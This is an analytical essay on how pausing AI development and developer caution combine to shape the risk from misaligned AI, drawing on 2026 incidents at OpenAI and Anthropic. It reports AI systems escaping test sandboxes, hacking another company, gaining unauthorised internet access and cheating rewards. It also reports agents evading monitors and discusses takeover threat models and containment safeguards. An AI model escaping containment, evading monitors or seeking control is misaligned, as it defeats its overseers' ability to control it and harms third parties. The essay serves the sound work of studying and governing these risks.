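# Pausing and developer caution in AI scenarios: how each combination changes the risk from misaligned AI

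## The two questions and the terms they need

Several AI companies aim to build systems that outperform human experts at most mental work, and some researchers fear that people would lose control of such systems. Because nobody can test this in advance, much of the writing on the danger takes the form of scenarios, which are accounts of how the coming years might go. Two questions sort a large share of them: does the development of more capable AI pause, and how careful are the companies or state projects leading it?

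A pause here means any deliberate stop or limit on building more capable AI, whether by one developer or many. A careful developer is willing to give up speed, money or market position to lower the risk that its systems have aims nobody intended, and is competent enough to lower it. A careless developer lacks the will or the competence. Pausing and carefulness both come in degrees, but treating each as a yes-or-no question gives four combinations.

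| | No pause | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Careless developers** | Companies race to be first, and safety work gets whatever time is left over. | Governments cap computing power, companies learn little in the meantime, and the race resumes when the cap comes off. |
| **Careful developers** | A company keeps up with its rivals because it expects them to do worse, and spends heavily on safety as it goes. | The United States and China agree to hold the pace down, and companies use the years to solve safety problems. |

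All four have counterparts in the literature. Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells stories of a world that races ahead with little preparation. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* imagines a careful developer called Magma, whose only objective is to minimise the risk of takeover by AI or by a group of humans, and which will take dangerous steps to do so. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario of a pause with careful developers, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of its authors, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

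The example of a pause with careless developers comes from a tabletop game. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, described it in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the game, governments restricted the computing power for AI development but couldn't see what developers did with it. Few people could work with the AI systems, so safety research barely advanced over several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, developers raced, and misaligned systems took over. The example fits the class only loosely, because the rules of the pause kept the developers from learning much. But careless developers have little reason to pause on their own, so in this class someone else will usually have imposed the pause.

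### Misalignment, takeover and takeoff

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, though published definitions vary. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts writers who define misalignment by a system's goals with others, such as Joe Carlsmith, who define it as unintended behaviour that stems from problems with the system's objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines it by behaviour, as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

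That last list leaves a choice open, since developers and society may want different things. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system will work towards bad outcomes if the people it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals. A dictator's perfectly obedient AI is aligned in this sense. But it would arguably count as misaligned under one of the definitions in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), which depends on whether a model optimises for undesirable effects in the world. Under the narrower definition, the harm the dictator does is misuse or concentration of power, which is just as serious but has different remedies.

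One can also question whether AI systems have goals at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) speaks of their goals only "insofar as they can be said to have goals". A workable definition, from Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), is that a system's goals are the outcomes it robustly represents as having high value and uses to choose between actions. A system can also act without goals, by following heuristics that lead straight from a situation to an action. Ngo thought in 2022 that most systems worked mainly by heuristics, and he expected them to rely mainly on goals as they came to act coherently over longer periods.

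A misalignment failure is harm that misalignment causes, and its severity varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody intended the message, and it had few consequences. In the more serious incident that Kokotajlo discusses with 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI system under test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its isolated environment and hack a separate company, Hugging Face.

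Takeover, at the far end of the range, means that misaligned AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. A rogue program hiding from the police on stolen laptops has not taken over. Takeover does not require that anyone die, although Barnett and Scher think human extinction would probably follow (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). The usual explanation for why a system would seek control, even without malice, is that it can pursue any final aim better if nobody switches it off and it has more resources. Systems whose goals conflict with human interests may therefore prefer a world in which they are fully in charge, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says.

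Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Ngo argues that it is possible because skull size and the speed of neurons limit human brains. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which partly explains why humans think so much better than chimpanzees, and engineers regularly triple the size of neural networks. He grants that the claim is uncertain because little data bears on it directly.

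Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The idea is that AI systems that can do AI research help build better ones, which do the research even faster, creating a feedback loop. Kokotajlo uses the word more narrowly, for the point at which AI research becomes fully automatic, and his median date for that is the end of 2028. Under the broader definition, his date marks the start of takeoff but not its length, which a pause would try to change.

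### Why training can produce unintended aims

Developers train an AI system rather than programming its aims directly. They adjust a neural network over many attempts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, but the score is only a proxy for what they want. Ngo describes an experiment in which people watched through a camera and rewarded a system when it seemed to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. He argues that training on a larger scale reinforces the aims developers meant to reward, such as honesty, but also others, such as giving answers that merely sound right and seeking money or influence, which help with almost any task. Better scoring removes only part of the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that even with a correct specification, a system may learn an aim other than the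 intended one, and the difference may show only in situations that training never covered. Ngo adds that once a system understands how its training works, it can score well whatever its aims are, so good behaviour in training is no longer good evidence of those aims.

People disagree about how far this has gone in practice. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the wording of a task but miss its point, or push so hard to complete it that it breaks rules any person would respect, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly working towards something unrelated. Barak, who has ties to OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, admits that he has neither defined the idea precisely nor shown that it will hold for stronger systems. The Hugging Face break-in is consistent with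 his description, since it looks more like overreach on an assigned test than a secret plan. It also supports his concession that bounded misalignment can do serious damage.

Time and effort affect the risk of misalignment because the remedies are research and engineering, which require both. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. A capable misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on quick trial and error. They might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. A safe system may also need more computing power, and therefore a longer training run. Barak emphasizes effort. He is optimistic that misalignment can shrink as capabilities grow, and thinks this depends more on execution and investment than on new discoveries. Both views are informed judgements, and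 the *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether current lines of research will be enough.

### Forecasts, recommendations and conditional estimates

Writers on this subject make three kinds of statement that are easy to confuse: forecasts of what will happen, recommendations about what should happen, and conditional estimates of the risk if a particular event happens, whether or not that event is likely or wise.

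The AI Futures Project has published both a forecast and a recommendation in the same narrative form. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, was the team's "best guess", as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on national security law. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, but most of its events are forecasts of what would happen if governments followed its main advice. Kokotajlo gives the example of a dividend that the United States pays to its citizens and, in smaller amounts, to foreigners. The team recommends a dividend that includes some foreign aid. It would prefer more equal payments but thinks foreigners would receive less.

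Conditional estimates cause more trouble because they are single numbers that look like forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 0.75–3% chance that the plan happens and ends in catastrophe. That product leaves out futures without the plan, which make up the other 80–95% of the probability. To get an overall forecast, one has to multiply the probability of each class of future by the risk within it and add up the results.

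Comparing conditional estimates can also mislead. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in his Plan A, which assumes the most political will, and at 75% in his Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The 68-point gap does not measure the effect of a pause, because a world with the will for Plan A would probably also have more cautious companies and better-informed governments, which would lower the risk even without a pause. Asking about pausing and developer caution separately is a way to distinguish their effects, though no one has data that would separate them cleanly.

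Barak reasons in the opposite direction, from outcome to cause. He supposes that the arrival of highly capable AI has gone very badly and guesses that the cause was a "hot mess" of many interacting troubles with no single culprit. That guess is compatible with his belief that things will more likely than not go well. It isn't comparable with Greenblatt's figures, which estimate how often a given plan fails.

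Barnett and Scher make all three kinds of statement in one document. They forecast that the default course of development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, and they recommend building the means to halt frontier development worldwide and eventually using them. They also rate the danger of losing control of AI as low under a worldwide halt, medium where states restrain each other by threatening sabotage, and high under both a race led by the US government and light regulation. For the low rating, they assume that the halt happens, and they list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. A reader who doubts that governments could manage a halt can accept the rating and still reject the recommendation.

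Someone can also recommend a course of action while thinking it will probably fail. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* advises a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months on how to make the best of limited resources, and grants that takeover is arguably the most likely result of following its advice. Other scenario sets make no claim about likelihood or merit. The think tank CFG offers five futures to show policymakers how different assumptions lead to different problems, and says it is not predicting a single outcome.

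### Likelihood, speed and warning

For each of the four combinations, we need to know how likely a misalignment failure is, how soon it would come, and how much warning people would get. A single risk figure covers only the likelihood, and the three do not necessarily change together.

Speed can be measured by the calendar or from the start of takeoff. A twenty-year halt followed by a six-month takeoff would put a failure far in the future but still leave people very little time to react to it. Kokotajlo worries about a similar case, in which an agreement breaks down after years of continued data-centre construction around the world and the race resumes with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. His plan therefore calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses.

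A warning helps only if there is a visible sign of trouble, early enough to matter, and somebody is willing to act on it. Barak thinks careful monitoring throughout training would probably catch a model that began to scheme. Kokotajlo fears failures that stay hidden until it is too late. Leaders may also ignore signs they can see. In one of the roughly 100 tabletop exercises that Kokotajlo's team has run, the AI systems at several companies widely warned that they might not be able to align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives ordered them to go faster. In other games, an AI system's escape from a data centre persuaded presidents to shut development down, usually too late. Players in these games are guessing how leaders would behave, so the games illustrate ways a warning can fail but do not measure how often it would.

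## What counts as a pause

The broad definition of a pause covers both a company delaying one training run for two weeks and a treaty freezing the field for twenty years, which would affect the risk from misaligned AI very differently. Everyday usage is no more precise, and applies the word to both a single company and the whole field. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News called this a pause in the headline *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But in the same essay as the announcement, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development across the whole field "both infeasible and undesirable".

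### Five features

Pauses can differ in who stops, which activity they stop, what triggers the stop, how long it lasts and what ends it.

A pause may cover one company, every company in a country, or every frontier developer, meaning those building the most capable current models. Who it covers largely determines whether other developers continue their work.

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model gains its basic abilities by learning from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then practises tasks for a score. Running a model is called inference, and giving people access to it, inside or outside the company, is called deployment. A pause can cover any of these activities, as well as research into better training methods or the production of AI chips. Whatever it leaves out can keep improving. For instance, if developers stop only their large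 training runs, they can still refine their methods and collect chips, which creates an overhang.

Holding back a release isn't strictly a pause, and it does little to slow the frontier, because the developer can still build on the model. Stopping the use of a model inside the company is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in new ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI cut off access and used the failures to write better tests. Cutting off access directly restricts only deployment, but AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's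 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. If so, taking a model away from a company's staff could also delay the next one.

A pause may follow an accident, a worrying test result, a political decision, or a developer's own conclusion that its standards are too low. A pause of fixed length ends on schedule, whether or not anything has become safer. Tying the end to a safety standard avoids this, but then somebody has to judge whether developers have met it, and a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own readiness.

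With these features we can separate four things that people commonly call a pause:

| | Who stops | What stops | Usual trigger | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-company stop** | One developer | Part of its training or internal use | An incident, a test result or the company's own caution | Days to months | The company decides it is ready |
| **Conditional commitment to stop** | One developer or several | Nothing yet | A danger sign named in advance | Until safeguards catch up | Safeguards catch up, or the developer drops the promise |
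| **Coordinated slowdown** | All leading developers, by agreement or law | Growth in capability beyond a limit that rises in steps | A political decision | Usually years | The last limit goes, or the deal collapses |
| **Halt** | All leading developers, in most proposals | Frontier development | A political decision | No fixed end date | Convincing evidence of safety, or collapse |

A conditional commitment differs from the other kinds of pause because it delays nothing when a developer makes it. It causes a delay later only if tests detect the danger in time and the developer keeps its word when stopping has become expensive. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A scenario that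 contains only such promises therefore has no pause until someone acts on one.

During a slowdown, developers keep building stronger systems at a chosen pace and learning from them. A halt stops that development, so they have to do their safety research on the systems they already have. Someone also has to decide to end a halt, whereas a slowdown can loosen on a schedule.

### The 2023 open letter

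In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed within months, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

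No pause followed, but the request is still a useful test of the definition because the signatories specified most of the five features. They asked every laboratory to stop immediately, without waiting for a particular accident or test result. The request covered only training above a certain level, and the signatories said explicitly that they were not asking for a pause in AI development generally. The pause was to last at least six months. The signatories hoped that laboratories and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety rules, but they did not make the end of the pause depend on the quality of those rules.

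Even with full compliance, the proposal would have had two weaknesses. A limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped only the developers who had already reached it, so OpenAI would have stood still while its rivals kept training up to that level. The limit would also have been hard to apply, since nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it. Regulators would probably have had to limit the computing power used in training instead, which doesn't account for improvements in method. No pause happened because nobody with the power to stop the laboratories tried to, and the laboratories did not volunteer, rather than because of either weakness.

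### OpenAI's stops in August and September 2026

Three years later, two leading developers did stop parts of their work, for their own reasons. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

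OpenAI described the larger stop on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had done no RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and had used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments and extend its monitoring. A second reason for caution was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold and would not let many Astra workloads restart until they had moved to more secure systems.

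During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, and some Astra training that already met the new requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI therefore paused only certain runs, although these included the ones that mattered most for its next models.

The large run restarted on August 28, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs while preparing to release Astra. The pause therefore ended in stages, so "two weeks" is too short for some of the work and too long for the rest. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, which leaves less for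 other work even after every run resumes.

OpenAI's second stop was shorter but seems to have been broader. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The stop had evidently also covered the company's internal use of the models.

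During the pause, OpenAI kept AI agents running only to have teams of them try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in places, using previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Before restarting, OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and concluded that no route had let agents trivially reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

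Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the decision to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company gave its account of the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. The same article describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes. The fixes may well have been good, but a stop that ends on the developer's word alone gives rivals and governments little to rely on.

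### Anthropic's stops over the summer and in November 2026

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had just insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly paused internal ones, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests.

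Anthropic also paused the higher-risk RL environments for those models "for several weeks". An RL environment is a set of practice tasks and the software in which the model attempts them. During the pause, the company built a classifier that flags attempts to probe or escape the environment, and trained the classifier in a way meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better version of the classifier. Anthropic gave no exact dates and didn't mention pausing pretraining or lower-risk environments. Its two statements are therefore compatible, since a company can pause its riskiest environments without slowing down much overall.

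Earlier in the year Anthropic had taken steps that slowed its work without stopping it. In April it froze all changes to the RL environments for its main models for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL. Moving that many people probably delays the next model, much as a short pause would. But if every shift of staff towards safety counted as a pause, careful developers would be pausing all the time, and pausing and carefulness would no longer be separate questions.

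The November delay is a more straightforward case. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage of Amodei's essay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it could then meet. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to work on alignment and to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, whereas the other stops all followed something going wrong.

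UA.News reports, citing the notes to the essay, that smaller-scale research continues inside Anthropic and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The delay has no fixed end date. Amodei said the company would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January, so Anthropic will again be judging its own progress.

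As of the start of December 2026, OpenAI has been training its most capable models again for two months, and Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of one model until at least January.

### One developer or the whole frontier

All these stops fit the broad definition of a pause, but whether they belong in the "pause" row of a scenario table depends on how much they delay the frontier. Suppose the leading company would finish a certain model in June and its nearest rival would finish an equally capable one in September. If the leader stops for two months, the first such model arrives in August. If it stops for six months, the first arrives in September, from the rival. A stop by the leader alone therefore delays the frontier by the length of the stop or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter, and a stop by the second-place company alone doesn't delay it.

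Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those numbers, no American company could delay the frontier by more than a few months on its own, however long it stopped. OpenAI's two stops halted RL training for about 25 days in total, although they did not cover the same work. If OpenAI was ahead at the time, the stops may have delayed the world's most capable model by up to that much. They would also have cut OpenAI's lead by the same amount, because its rivals kept their schedules, so a developer can delay the frontier this way only until its lead is gone.

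The length of a stop doesn't fully determine how much it holds back progress. Research that continues during the stop can make up some of the loss, as Amodei expects. A stop of a given length also holds back more when progress is faster. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, a complete six-week stop would hold back about as much progress on well-specified tasks as a twelve-week stop would have then.

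One reason to count these stops anyway is that they show a large developer can interrupt its most important training runs, set conditions for restarting and survive commercially, which people could reasonably have doubted in 2023. Another is that they might spread. Amodei argues that responsible practices at one company put pressure on others, because job candidates and customers begin to ask for them. If every leading developer copied the stops at about the same time, the frontier would slow without a treaty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer stops probably overlapped for part of August.

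I find little evidence of spreading so far, however.

Each company had just had an incident of its own, which is enough to explain its summer stop without assuming that it copied the other. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's November essay within hours, but they proposed a future rule that would set flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. Neither company's stops limited Google, xAI or the Chinese developers.

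In its August post, Anthropic makes roughly the right distinction between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry and should be verifiable. It presented its own pauses as the first kind and called for the second to begin as soon as possible.

For sorting scenarios, a stop therefore counts as a pause if it delays every developer at or near the frontier, not just one. By that standard, the 2026 stops all belong to scenarios with no pause. They are examples of burning the lead, and they are relevant to the other question, how careful the developers are.

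The threshold is based on effects, so a pause needs no formal agreement to meet it, and a signed agreement that developers ignore doesn't count. Even a proposal as weak as the 2023 letter would have counted if every developer had complied, because nobody could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. There is also no minimum length, so a joint stop of two weeks would count, though it would leave the risk almost unchanged.

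National pauses are hard to classify. If Amodei is right about how far Chinese models trail American ones, a law that stopped every American developer would delay the whole frontier at first. Chinese developers would catch up after 6 to 12 months, or sooner if they sped up, and from then on the law would hold back only the American part of the frontier.

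## What counts as a careful developer

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up training time in 2026, which is some evidence of caution. But a company that stops training can still handle its systems badly, and a company may want to stop but feel unable to. It helps to split caution into three parts: the willingness to make sacrifices for safety, the competence to turn those sacrifices into lower risk, and the ability to make them without falling so far behind competitors that the company's choices no longer matter.

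A developer can have the will to be careful but lack the competence. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own safety policy and found lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some of its tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, although Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely. OpenAI had a comparable lapse in September 2026, when it made a configuration error only weeks after a pause meant to strengthen its research environments.

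The other parts can also exist separately. A company far ahead of its rivals has room to slow down, but its leaders may not want to. Another may employ skilled safety researchers, and so have much of the competence it needs, while its managers ignore them. A company with both will and competence has little room to slow down if a reckless rival is a few weeks behind.

For sorting scenarios, a developer counts as careful if it has will and competence, even if it lacks room, because room depends mostly on what rivals and governments do. Without room, its caution may not improve safety much. A pause is one way to give it room.

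### Four regimes and the safety-case standard

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a finer division in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), with four regimes that differ in how much effort a developer puts into preventing misalignment failures. The last column below applies the three-part split to his descriptions.

| Regime | Situation | Parts of caution present |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety case** | The developer holds itself to a standard that would make the overall risk minimal if everyone met it | Will, competence and room |
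| **Rushed reasonable developer** | The developer takes the risk seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be thorough | Will and competence, with little room |
| **Rushed unreasonable developer** | The developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them | Little will or competence |
| **Existential war** | The developer's side is fighting for survival and would as soon lose to AI as to the enemy | No room, and no will to risk defeat for safety |

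The first two regimes contain careful developers, and the third contains careless ones. The state project at war in the fourth also counts as careless here because it will no longer give up speed to lower the risk, even if it is competent and has thought hard about the danger.

The first regime is named after the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of some disaster below a set figure; an argument that the system meets the objective; evidence for the argument; and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. The developer has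 to explain why following the rules or running the usual tests makes the outcome safe, not just show that it has done these things.

Shlegeris usually takes the standard to mean that the developer wants the chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of deployment to be below 1%, and below 5% if the model tries hard to subvert the safety measures. If a model escapes only when it tries hard, a developer that just meets the 5% limit meets the 1% limit only if the chance of the model trying is below 20%. Such a developer therefore needs some evidence about the model's aims as well as good containment.

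Other safety cases could be far stricter. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues limit the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. A system with a 1% chance of escaping would meet that limit only if fewer than one escape in 100,000 led to such an event.

It is doubtful that any developer could make a convincing safety case for a very capable system. For a weak model, the developer can argue that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. For a dangerous one, the developer has to show that safeguards would hold or that the model wouldn't misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. They also report an older criticism from other industries, that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to produce and review well. There is little empirical evidence either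 way, although most practitioners think safety cases work.

A developer that insisted on a safety case might have to wait years for the necessary research, and Shlegeris thinks competitive pressure will probably keep developers from holding themselves to that standard. If carefulness required a safety case, hardly any scenario without a pause would contain a careful developer, so the rushed reasonable developer is a better standard.

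### Ten employees who worry about misalignment

Shlegeris's main example belongs to the third regime. In it, ten people inside an AI company are seriously concerned about catastrophic misalignment, while the company as a whole says it cares about the risk but does little about it. He imagines them with about 3% of the company's computing power and a fair amount of freedom, because employees can start projects without much permission. They have little political capital, so their measures must take few resources, and the company will drop any that make colleagues' work harder.

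He thinks ten such people are much better than none. They could gather concrete evidence of danger, make it harder for AI systems to escape, and try to build a model that people could trust with more of the work. Their best strategy depends on the competition. If their company is one of several equals, they should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe, since researchers elsewhere can do the work that benefits everyone. If it is the clear leader, more careful companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt. (Such a leader is hardly "rushed" by its rivals, so the name of the regime fits this version badly.)

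In a comment on the essay, Rohin objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anybody's work harder. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated production systems are and how many constraints the people running them face. His one exception was monitoring the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disrupt some work but probably not much.

Rohin also disputed the computing budget. Ten people are about 1% of a research staff of 1,000, so 1% of the computing power is a natural starting point. A commenter who had argued for the higher figure thought some requests would be so obviously reasonable that the ten could get more than their share. Rohin estimated about 0.3%, arguing that safety staff use less computing power than people building stronger models and that the company would value their work less.

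The disagreement about computing power matters less than it seems, since Rohin thinks people can do useful safety work with 0.3% of it. His first objection is more serious, because a measure that inconveniences nobody can't stop anybody from doing something dangerous. Monitoring can still reveal trouble, but someone with authority then has to interrupt the work. Ten employees could therefore give people better warning of a failure without making one much less likely.

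Other commenters added that a secretive company might keep the ten from learning what other teams do, or might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Shlegeris has since become less keen on the plan, and now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety. A company with ten such employees still counts as careless, because the category depends on the will of the people who make its decisions.

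### Sharing the concern or tolerating it

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris drew a further distinction between two hypothetical companies that each accept a 20% slowdown for safety, both advised by someone worried about misalignment. The first shares the adviser's values and beliefs, and hurries only because it thinks it would be disastrous if a rival that is a year behind caught up. The second cares much less about misalignment but tolerates its safety staff and wants to keep its critics quiet.

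The first company will choose the measures that remove the most risk for a given slowdown. If researchers invent a technique that causes less delay, the company gets more safety for the same slowdown. It will also do more for safety as its technical position improves, because it gains less from extra speed. Shlegeris notes that this effect is weaker in practice because technical advances leak to competitors.

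The second company may do just as well with a small budget if its safety staff can bargain directly, for example by threatening to quit, and can choose what the company does in return. But if it is responding to regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, it will look for the easiest way to satisfy them. That could be a conspicuous measure that barely lowers the risk, and the 20% slowdown would then reduce the risk much less than it does at the first company. During a pause, only the first company could be relied on to use the extra time well.

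The amount a company spends on safety is therefore a poor measure of how careful it is. Shlegeris also doubts that regulators will fix this by setting a maximum level of risk. He expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which would seem insane to a regulator who believed it. If regulators set a limit and companies produce assessments that put their risk below it, he expects to think the assessments are wrong.

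### Promises that depend on competitors

Outsiders can't observe a company's will directly, so they rely on signs such as published promises, independent gradings, spending, and delays. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the hardest promise to interpret. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

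Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced that commitment with narrower ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to do alone. The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

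In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

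The promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that most worries people who write about racing. They may also seldom apply. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the policy doesn't say how many months make a significant lead, so Anthropic decides whether it has one.

Part of the first condition may already hold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a November 10, 2026 filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably fell short of the threshold. But the promise to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

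Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical problems. First, the danger levels were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so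 loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

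Critics object that Anthropic's promise lapses when it becomes hard to keep. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop among his reasons to distrust the company, a list that the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi made a more basic objection. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that raises the industry's standards, and says this works better from the front of the race. thezvi replies that even the best current standards are badly inadequate, and that spreading them therefore doesn't justify speeding up the race.

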